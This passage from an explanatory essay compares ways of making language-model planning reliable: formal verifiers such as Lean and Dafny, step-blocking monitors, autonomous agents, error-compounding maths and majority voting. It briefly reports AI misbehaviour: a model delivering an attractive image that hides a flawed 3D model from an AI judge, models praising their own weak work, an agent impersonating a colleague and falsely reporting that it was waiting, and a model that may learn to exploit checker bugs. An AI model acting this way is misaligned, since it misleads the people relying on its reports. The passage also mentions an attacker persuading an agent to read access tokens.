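Python is much slower than C++, so matching the learned heuristics is impressive. The test tasks were also far larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks instead of 29. R1's heuristics solved 130 more tasks than FF in Python, but three domains account for 112 of those, and in Floortile R1's heuristics solved 4 tasks while FF solved 10.

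All the model calls in the study cost about $7. The R1 calls cost 77 cents per domain, or less than a cent per test task. If planning one task directly with a model cost five cents, the heuristics would recover their cost after 16 tasks, not counting the computer time for training and search.

These figures are for tasks that already have a PDDL file. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) loosens this requirement somewhat by describing tasks in Rust, a general programming language, which can cover problems that are hard to express in PDDL. Somebody still has to describe the task, and Katz and colleagues admit that models struggle to work out which features of the world a state should record. Classical PDDL also can't describe a goal about an unknown number of objects. For example, an agent that has to pay all of a user's friends through an app doesn't know how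 many friends there are until it has asked the app. A policy can handle this with an ordinary loop, so Katz and colleagues think the policy route is closest to realistic work with software. It is also the route where a mistake goes straight into the plan unless a verifier checks the result.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the strongest working example of letting a model write freely and then checking strictly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the papers cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language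 for computer-checked proofs.

A Lean file contains a formal statement of a theorem and its proof, which may come from a person, a language model or an automatic search. Lean turns the proof into a proof object, a complete record of the argument, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks it. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that soundness therefore doesn't depend on the tools that built the proof. This is the same argument as for LLM-Modulo, applied to problems where nobody could have given the model a list of options beforehand.

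OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean checks preventing errors, but three papers are weak evidence. Even if Lean code made no difference, all three would have come from the 55% of papers without it about one time in six. How the check works is a better reason to trust the checked proofs.

What the kernel certifies is that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't tell whether this is the statement that the mathematician had in mind. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

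for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. The mistake would be discovered here because no proof could pass. A faulty statement that is true but too easy would be more dangerous, since its proof would pass.

Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but "checked in Lean" doesn't always mean that the whole paper was checked.

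Comparing the two statements is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but not always. The company Axiom's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not heard of anybody who had carefully checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

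The check also relies on the kernel being correct. The July 2026 release notes for Lean (2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account that the bug came to light through a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited it, which Ramana Kumar had produced with AI assistance and published. The developers released a fix within an hour of the formal report.

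A second, independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, so running both gives extra protection. The protection is incomplete because, according to Lean's release notes, nanoda accepted a false proof that exploited a different bug, which has also been fixed. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a model that has learned to do whatever passes the check is more of a worry.

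### Material models that break the laws of physics

Engineering problems often have neither a complete formal proof nor a list of allowed steps. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had language models design material models, which predict the stress in a material such as rubber or brain tissue when it deforms. The language model wrote a Python program containing a small neural network, which was then trained on measurements.

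Such a material model has to satisfy nine physical conditions. For example, stretching rubber and letting it return to its original shape must not create energy, and the undeformed rubber must store none. Experts know how to build networks that satisfy most of these conditions automatically. They can, for instance, subtract the network's output for the undeformed material so that its stored energy is always zero. But these guarantees hold only if the code is correct, and a language model may get it wrong, so somebody has to check it.

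Tacke and colleagues tested the programs numerically on many deformations. They also added a second language model as an inspector, which read the code and sent back any that seemed to violate a condition. In a third version, the inspector could run the numerical tests when unsure. The table gives the share of approved material models that passed all the tests.

| Setup | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
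|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 90% | 47% |
| Inspector reads the code | 95% | 60% |
| Inspector can also run tests | 93% | 83% |

One in ten of Opus's unchecked models was physically invalid, as were more than half of Kimi's. The inspector helped, but it wasn't a sound verifier, since 5% of the models that Opus approved were still invalid. It also caused unnecessary work, because 97% of the models that Opus rejected from reading the code were valid.

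An engineer could instead run the numerical tests on every model and discard those that fail. Tacke and colleagues didn't do this because they wanted to measure what the language models themselves understood, but that reason doesn't apply to an engineer. The tests are still weaker than Lean's kernel. They can prove that a model is invalid, but a model that passes may still fail under a deformation that wasn't sampled.

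### Checking a plan before carrying it out

An invalid material model can go in the bin. An airline's customer-service agent can't take back a cancellation so easily, so it helps to check the plan before anything happens. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, do this with Dafny, a program that tries to prove properties of code. The model writes a plan with branches, which may look up a reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked, and cancel only if it was within 24 hours. Before the agent calls any tool, Dafny tests three things:

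- Every call meets the tool's preconditions.
- The plan can't get stuck before it reaches an end state.
- Every path through the plan follows the company's policy.

The plan above fails the third test because the airline also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The model gets the error message and can revise the plan up to eight times. It can also use sub-plans for standard procedures, which Dafny has already verified.

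In the main setup, a verified plan only guides the model carrying it out, and the model may deviate. He and colleagues therefore added a monitor that blocks any call that would break a rule. In their tests with GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks, there were 13 violations with unverified plans, 12 with verified plans and sub-plans, and none with the monitor. The monitor is the hard constraint, and it excludes forbidden actions one step at a time, much as the structure-first designs do.

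The verified plan adds a way to finish the task when the monitor blocks a call, because the agent can look up the plan's next step. The plan also covers required steps that blocking calls can't enforce, such as reading a file back after writing it.

With the full system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best competing safeguard and 52% with the policy only in the prompt. The cost per task rose from 32 to 80 cents. The result was less clear on a set of long office tasks. Without safeguards, Opus finished 30% of them, but only 12% without breaking a rule. The full system finished 19%, all within the rules. It had no violations across all 207 tasks and four models, largely because its monitor blocks exactly what He and colleagues count as a violation. They checked the rules by hand and corrected some while auditing the results.

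### How many tries a check costs

Let q be the probability that an answer passes the check. If the tries are independent, the expected number E follows from a short argument. The first try always takes place, and with probability 1 − q the system is then back where it started:

E = 1 + (1 − q)E, so E = 1/q

For the material models, this gives 1.1 tries with Opus and 2.1 with Kimi. At such rates, generating and rejecting is hard to beat.

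It gets much worse for long answers if a single bad step spoils the whole. If each of L steps is allowed with probability r, independently of the others, then q = r^L. The expected numbers of tries are:

| Chance that a step is allowed | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.9 | about 38,000 | over 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.7 | about 23,000 |
| 0.999 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can write correct plans about ten times as long in the same number of tries. Better models have therefore made checking whole plans afterwards practical for much longer tasks than in 2024.

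Real tries aren't independent, however, because some tasks are harder than others. In the airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, 48.5% of plans passed Dafny at the first attempt. Eight independent tries at that rate would leave 0.5% of plans unverified, but 4.4% remained unverified, even though the model could use the error messages. Without sub-plans, 23.3% passed at the first attempt and 37% never passed, compared with the 12% that independent tries would leave. If half of the tasks have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.1, calculating from the average q of 0.5 gives two tries per task, but the true average is 5.6. Where q is zero, no number of tries is enough, so the system needs a limit on tries.

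To compare this with excluding bad steps during generation, let g be the cost of writing an answer and v the cost of checking it. Let B be the additional cost of building a structure that enforces the rules step by step, spread over n problems, and e the cost of each answer it produces, including any search to avoid dead ends. Excluding is cheaper when

B/n + e < (g + v)/q

Rejection therefore suits short answers, capable models and problems that come up only a few times. It also needs a check that takes reasonably little compute, which isn't always available. When Anthropic asked the Xena blog's writer to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory, and compiling the proof required a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

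Exclusion suits long sequences of similar steps, especially if a formal description already exists. The PDDL file that VAL needs to check a plan can also supply the list of allowed actions, so B may be small. For some rules, effort hardly matters because the rule determines when the check must happen. A material model can be tested for creating energy only once the program is complete, and a refund has to be checked before the agent pays it.

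## The case for letting the model plan by itself

Restricting a model's options and checking its answers both require someone to define an acceptable answer beforehand. People who prefer autonomous planning think this is often impossible, and that fixed steps hold capable models back.

The usual definitions of "workflow" and "agent" come from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024). In a workflow, models and tools follow paths laid down in code, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones. *Workflow vs. Agent* adds a test for unclear cases, based on what chooses the next action while the system is running. A system with many branches, retries and votes is still a workflow if programmers wrote every branch. If the model can change the steps partway through, the system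 is an agent, even if it started from a diagram of those steps.

### Steps that nobody foresaw

When a programmer fixes a bug, the number of files to change depends on the bug, so nobody can write out the steps before seeing it. The steps in research likewise depend on the question. Martin (2025), an engineer, describes building a research assistant as a workflow in 2024. One model call divided every request into report sections, even when another approach would have suited the question better, and parallel calls then researched and wrote the sections. The workflow didn't let the model call tools, meaning other programs, because models were still unreliable at this. A few months later models had become good at using tools, but the workflow's design kept it from benefiting.

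Suppose the steps of a workflow can solve a fraction k of all tasks, and the model succeeds on a fraction s of those. The workflow's success rate is then k·s, which can never exceed k, however good the model becomes. An agent with success rate a solves more tasks as soon as

a > k·s

If k is 0.8 and s is 0.95, the workflow solves 76% of tasks. It is better than an agent that solves 50%, but worse than a later agent that solves 90%, even though the workflow itself has not got worse. A list of allowed actions suffers less from this problem because it leaves the order open, but the model still can't take an action that isn't on the list.

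Agents can also recover from mistakes. The calculation that made long plans look hopeless assumed that one bad step spoils the whole answer. That assumption doesn't hold for a coding agent that runs the tests, reads the error message and repairs its code. Anthropic considers such feedback crucial, while warning that an agent's errors can build up. Feedback helps little if the agent can't undo the step, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

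Success rates also leave out what failures cost. A workflow that fails may simply stop, whereas an agent may do something forbidden. Count each solved task as 1, let h be the share of tasks in which the agent breaks an important rule, and let D be the damage from one violation. If the workflow never breaks the rule, the agent is preferable only when

a − h·D > k·s

With a = 0.9 and h = 0.01, D must be below 14. If one violation does more harm than 14 solved tasks do good, the workflow is better even though it solves fewer tasks.

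Better models raise a and probably lower h, but a model that plans well in general can still fail on the next task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the competition winners in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. The best classical planner failed on 126, but when a sound planner fails, it returns no plan rather than an invalid one.

### Tasks without a formal description

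A formal planning task needs a set of goal states, and nobody can write down that set for a logo or an advertising video. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark built from real freelance projects. They first tried a detailed scoring list for each project, but found that a design could satisfy the list and still fall short of professional standards. So they instead asked human evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

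This is a good argument against relying on formal planners for such projects, but it is also a problem for autonomous planning, because no program can fully check a result against a goal that nobody can write down. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with a language model. The Center adjusted this judge until it agreed with people about older models' work, then applied it to newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 made a misshapen 3D model but delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of that model, so a judge has to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

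Most projects do have some formal parts. The advertising video had to last about 60 seconds, and a program can check that without evaluating the video's quality.

### Weighing one step against another

A model that receives only one part of a task can't give something up there to gain more elsewhere. If a program prompts it only for the second day of the three-day trip, the model lacks the information to work out that a plain second day would allow the favourites on the first and third. It can suggest this trade-off if the prompt covers all three days.

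In Martin's report-writing system, separate model calls wrote the sections at the same time, so the sections often didn't fit together. Replacing the workflow with several agents did not help at first, because each agent still wrote its own section. Martin then had the system write the whole report in one go from everything the agents had collected. This version scored 43.5 on a benchmark for research reports, which put it in the top ten. Martin gives no score for the earlier versions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

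Anthropic's advice in 2024, however, was that models generally did better when a separate call handled each consideration. This makes sense when the considerations are independent, as when one call answers a user and another checks the request for inappropriate content, but the sections of a report depend on each other.

But a symbolic structure doesn't have to limit the model to narrow questions. The program that offers only the six affordable trips already lets the model compare whole trips and weigh the days against each other. If there were six million affordable trips, the model couldn't compare them all, and the program would have to narrow them down by criteria that somebody had expressed formally. A model given the whole task has a real advantage in such cases.

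### Structure that outlives its purpose

Developers call the software around a model its harness. Anyone who adds a component to a harness assumes that the model can't do that component's job alone, and this assumption may stop being true. In 2026, an Anthropic engineer described in detail a harness for building complete applications from a short request.

| Component | Reason for adding it | What happened to it |
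|---|---|---|
| Restarting the model with a clean memory and handover notes | Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as its memory filled up | Removed with Opus 4.5 |
| Building one feature at a time | Models lost track during long builds | Removed with Opus 4.6 |
| A separate planner that writes a specification | The model started too soon and built too little | Kept |
| A separate evaluator that tries out the application | Models praised their own mediocre work | Kept, but moved to the end of the build |

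Without the feature-by-feature rule, Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. The evaluator still found serious gaps, such as a record button that didn't record. The engineer's first attempt to simplify the harness had removed many components at once, which made the results worse and left it unclear which components mattered. The engineer concluded that the range of useful harnesses moves as models improve but doesn't shrink, which is a weaker claim than saying structure becomes obsolete.

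Coding agents are a more dramatic example. In 2024, researchers at Princeton built SWE-agent, which gave models special commands for searching and editing code. On a set of 300 software problems, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo had a solve rate 10.7 percentage points higher than an agent with only the ordinary Linux command line. mini-swe-agent's *Nano SWE Agent* reports that a year later, the same team found much of this tooling unnecessary. Their new agent, which has about 100 lines of code and uses only the command line, solves over 74% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench now uses this agent to compare models.

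Builders report that imposed structure can be harmful as well as unnecessary. Zunic, in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, recalls that the first agents at the company Browser Use had thousands of lines of abstractions, which worked until anyone tried to change something. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), which Martin wrote after joining the company, reports that Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on a test of difficult web searches when the harness passed it every search result in full, and 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results itself. The fixed arrangement clearly lowered the score, although the model also gained a new tool in the second setup. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people trusting its models with more of the work, but it deserves some credit for publishing its failed simplifications.

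None of the components in the table is strictly a symbolic structure, because the planner and the evaluator are language models and no component enforces a formal rule on the finished application. The components' history therefore shows that ways of organising a model's work go out of date, but not that hard constraints do.

### What the bitter lesson covers

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gave the best-known general argument against built-in structure. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He argued that, in the long run, general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge. His evidence was the history of four fields:

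- **Chess.** The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.
- **Go.** The same thing happened 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves.
- **Speech recognition.** Statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.
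- **Computer vision.** Networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and search and learning eventually worked better. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed.

Agent builders see a workflow as this kind of built-in knowledge, because it fixes one person's idea of how to solve a task. Martin quotes Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who advises adding the structure that today's computing power requires and removing it later. This is compatible with using workflows now, since Sutton himself says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. A workflow can therefore help a company that has to answer its customers this month.

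But the lesson is about knowledge of how to solve a problem, and a budget is part of the problem. Splitting the trip's budget into 33 a day is a human shortcut that a search can do without. The search still has to respect the limit of 100, because more computation can't change how much money the traveller has.

Go and chess support this distinction. AlphaZero learned to play both games without human examples, but *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) states that it had "perfect knowledge of the game rules". It used the rules during its search to work out the position after each sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score the result. In a planning task, the function γ and the set of goal states provide this information. Search is also one of the two methods that Sutton recommends, so searching through exactly defined actions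 is consistent with his lesson.

Descriptions of the physical world are a harder case. A list of what can happen in a kitchen is an approximation, unlike the rules of chess, which are complete. Sutton warns against building in simple accounts of space and objects because space and objects are endlessly complex. His argument therefore applies somewhat to a hand-written kitchen model, more to a fixed order of steps, and very little to a spending limit or a refund rule.

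It is also unclear how far the bitter lesson favours language models. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* adds that people have to write the texts language models learn from, while a chess program can generate as many games as it needs. The case for letting language models plan therefore has to rest on how well they plan.

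### Hard limits around an agent

Developers can let an agent choose its own steps and still prevent it from taking certain ones. In the same article where it advises developers to ask what they can stop doing, Anthropic recommends firm boundaries for security and cost. If an agent does everything through the command line, the harness receives only a line of text. With a dedicated tool for each sensitive action, a program can inspect the details, block the action or ask the user first. Anthropic suggests this particularly for actions that are hard to reverse. For example, a file-editing tool can block an overwrite if the file has changed since the model last read it.

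Some of these limits become more important as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system whose early version ran code written by Claude in the same place as the access tokens for other services, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read them. The engineers could have given each token narrow permissions, but this assumes that the model can't do much with a limited token, which is less safe to assume of a more capable model. Instead, they put the tokens where Claude's code can't reach them. The agent can still send its finished code to a repository, because the system sets up that connection beforehand.

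Some boundaries are less strict. In one mode of Anthropic's coding program, a second instance of Claude judges whether each command is safe, and that judgement can be wrong.

Mixed designs can also give some parts of a task to code and others to an agent. *Workflow vs. Agent* gives the example of a customer-service system in which a script handles simple refunds and an agent handles the other conversations. An agent can also decide when to call a fixed routine, such as one for booking a flight.

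### Progress on freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a good measure of models' progress on open-ended work. Its 240 projects include product animations, floor plans and data analysis, and took professionals an average of 29 hours each. The score is the share of projects in which human evaluators consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the model of the same name.

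The agents had no formal description of these projects and no fixed sequence of steps to follow. The Center for AI Safety found that their success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the hours a professional had needed. This is encouraging for autonomous planning, because if mistakes had built up steadily, the longest projects would probably have failed most often.

Better models account for only part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. In Anthropic's own table, Fable 5.1 scores 17.9% and Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%. If the setups were alike, this is better evidence that the model itself improved.

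The index also provides little evidence about constraints. Brand and Burnham point out that the projects are self-contained, start from a single written brief and mostly involve visual work. The score doesn't count broken rules separately, so it can't show whether an agent would respect a company's refund policy. Even at 41.3%, most of the work is not as good as the professional's.

The July agents also had some structure. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. This is the propose-and-check loop again, with a language model in place of a sound verifier. The Center found that this review improved the results, but didn't publish scores with and without it.

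## Can a model keep a long task correct without outside structure?

A well-known argument says that it can't. It uses the earlier calculation for plans that a single bad step spoils: if a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting n steps right is

pⁿ

If a model has a 0.99 chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 0.37. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.00004. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this argument to claim that models that write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs.

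The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around and ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect result falls to s:

n = ln s / ln p

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), a model with a 1% error rate can take about 69 steps, one with 0.1% about 690, and one with 0.01% about 6,900. The formula therefore shows how rare mistakes have to be in a long task, not that long tasks are impossible.

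It also assumes that every step is equally risky, that mistakes are independent, and that nobody repairs them. All three assumptions are wrong to some extent, and they don't all skew the result in the same direction.

### Mistakes cluster

If n counts tokens, the formula greatly underestimates the chance of a correct text. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, collect studies in which only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, while grammar and the preceding words largely determine the rest. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 carry a 1% risk of error and the others almost none, the chance of a correct text is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.40, compared with 0.00004 if every token carried that risk. Arbuzov and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they admit that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark. Their argument is a good reason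 to distrust per-token calculations, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

Counting actions is more sensible, and *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (Podstawski, 2026) does this for six classic algorithms on networks of 20 to 30 points. Borůvka's and Prim's algorithms connect every point using links with the lowest total weight, Dijkstra's finds shortest routes, two others visit the points in a prescribed order, and the last colours the points so that neighbours have different colours. At each step, the model reads the network and the current state and names one action. A program applies the action and writes out the next state, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the state itself.

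Podstawski trained two small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, separately for each algorithm. Without this training, they completed none of 1,800 runs. He then measured how often a model chose the right action from a correct state, and how often it got the right final answer when it had to continue from the results of its own earlier actions. The table gives his results for the larger model, Qwen2.5, next to what pⁿ predicts for runs of average length.

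| Algorithm | Right steps | Predicted right runs | Actual right runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first visit | 97.0% | 46% | 95.3% |
| Depth-first visit | 97.0% | 46% | 94.0% |
| Colouring | 99.2% | 82% | 86.0% |
| Borůvka | 92.9% | 17% | 25.3% |
| Prim | 87.7% | 4% | 14.7% |
| Dijkstra | 86.7% | 3% | 17.3% |

Step accuracy is a poor guide to whether a full run will be correct. On Borůvka's algorithm, the model gets 93% of steps right, but three in four runs end with the wrong answer. However, the formula underestimates full-run accuracy in every row, and by a wide margin for the two visiting algorithms.

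A model can make fewer mistakes and still fail more often, because mistakes are concentrated in a few difficult networks. The breadth-first visit had roughly 115 wrong steps over 150 networks, but only seven runs failed, so those seven probably contain most of the wrong steps. Colouring had only about 28 wrong steps, but they were spread across enough networks to make 21 runs fail. The comparison slightly favours the full runs, because Podstawski scored only their final answers, and an unusual order of steps can still lead to the right one.

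The study also shows how little it helps if a program merely keeps the records. Podstawski's program applied whatever action the model named, and with Borůvka's algorithm only 55% of runs ended with a set of links that connected every point without loops. A program that allowed only links between unconnected parts of the network would have guaranteed this. It would not have guaranteed the cheapest set, which depends on comparing prices correctly. (A program can do that too, of course. The algorithms are useful as a test precisely because the right action is known.)

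### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

Clustering makes it hard to tell whether a model becomes less reliable during a long task. The research organisation METR plots an agent's success rate against the time people need for the same task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that a constant risk of failure per minute could explain this curve. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

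*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support that conclusion either. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk per step and the other half 10%, and that neither risk changes. Over the first ten steps, 63% of runs survive. Of those, 75% survive the next ten. The risk seems to fall only because most runs of the hard tasks have already failed. Zhao also proves that a risk that rises during each task can produce the same kind of curve.

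Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the shared ones. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop, about half of it on one of the models. So p depends on what else is in the prompt, as well as on the model and the kind of step. This supports the structure-first practice of giving each call only the information it needs.

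### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that get repaired

More worryingly, Sinha and colleagues found that models can fail at a long task even when each step is easy. They gave models a dictionary that listed a number for each of many short words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan anything, and almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best model in the first group, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake by the fifteenth turn in more than half of its runs.

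They then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more mistakes a model saw in its own past answers, the more it made at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long conversations, but not with past mistakes. A plausible explanation is that models are trained to continue text, so they follow a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

Prompting ordinary models to write out their reasoning didn't fix this, and their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Only the Qwen3 versions trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Models trained to reason could also do far more in one turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and no more than six for DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning.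 By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Addition is a favourable case, because the model can add the numbers in any order, and all these models are now old. Still, even in 2025, some reasoning models didn't always drift off course.

Repairing mistakes can also keep the chance of success from falling as pⁿ, but the agent has to notice a mistake and act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

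Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, evidence contradicting the mistake, such as a search result, appeared before the end, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix only 35 of the runs. In most of the others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

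We can't use these figures to estimate how often agents repair their mistakes, because a collection of failures leaves out most runs with a successful repair. They do show that evidence of a mistake doesn't guarantee that an agent will repair it. A program that compares the evidence with the task's requirements and stops the run when they conflict doesn't depend on the agent noticing the conflict.

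### A million steps by voting

A designer can also reduce mistakes without any formal check, by asking a model the same question several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models of the time usually failed beyond six disks, or 63 moves, when they wrote out the whole solution.

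MAKER makes a separate series of calls for each move. It collects answers until one of them has k more votes than any other, then uses that answer and goes on to the next move. Assume that each vote is right with probability p and that there is only one competing wrong answer. The chance that the right answer wins follows from pairing up the possible sequences of votes. A sequence in which the right answer wins has some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so its probability is

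p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w

If every vote in it is reversed, the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k)

The first is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever w is. A right result is therefore that many times as likely as a wrong one, and the chance of a right result is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

For s steps, the chance of a perfect run is this number to the power of s:

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)^(−s)

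At an error rate of 1%, (1 − p)/p = 1/99. With k = 3, a vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps. The whole puzzle then has 1.08 wrong moves on average, and the chance of none is about e^(−1.08), or 34%. With k = 4, wrong moves are 99 times rarer, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99%.

| Error rate of a single answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |
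| 0.1% | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The extra reliability takes little extra computation. At these error rates, a step needs only slightly more than k votes on average. With a 1% error rate, a task with a million steps would need k = 4, and a task with a trillion would need k = 7. This works only if each vote is about a small step. Votes on long stretches rarely agree, because a single error anywhere makes two answers differ.

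Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning that got about one move in a thousand wrong. At that rate, it would have made about a thousand errors over the task's 1,048,575 moves. With k = 3, it made every move correctly, which counters the compounding argument.

But the experiment tests the division into tiny steps and the voting, not symbolic enforcement. The prompt contained the complete strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, then make the only legal move with another disk, and repeat. The model also wrote out the new position of all 20 disks after each move. The program threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, but it never checked whether a move was legal.

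Step 10,241 of the million shows what a check could have added. It took 18 votes, far more than any other step. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk of the third peg, which was actually disk 2, and moved disk 13 there. That move is illegal, so a precondition test would have rejected it. Whenever it isn't the smallest disk's turn, there is exactly one legal move, so a list of allowed actions would have left the model only one option. Meyerson and colleagues agree that a program can solve the whole puzzle, but they chose it because they could check every step.

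Voting is more interesting where no program can check the answers, but its assumptions are harder to meet there. The right answer has to be the most common one at every step. If a model is right only 40% of the time at some step, voting with k = 3 lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%. The system also has to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy when each answer names a disk and a peg but not when each is a paragraph of a report. Someone also has to divide the task into suitable small steps. In a preliminary experiment, a version of MAKER that divided up the work by itself multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy, given enough votes. This is encouraging, though multiplication is unusually easy to divide into parts.

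### Frontier models against classical planners

People gave MAKER its strategy. Corrêa and colleagues required the model to find the plan itself, in one attempt and without tools. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains and made many of them very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. For comparison, they gave three classical planners 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. In a second test, they replaced every name with a random string, which removes hints that help a model but not a planner.

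The table gives the number of solved tasks out of 45 for the best planner overall, Scorpion Maidu, and for two of the models.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini, scrambled names | GPT-5, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 38 | 40 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
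| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
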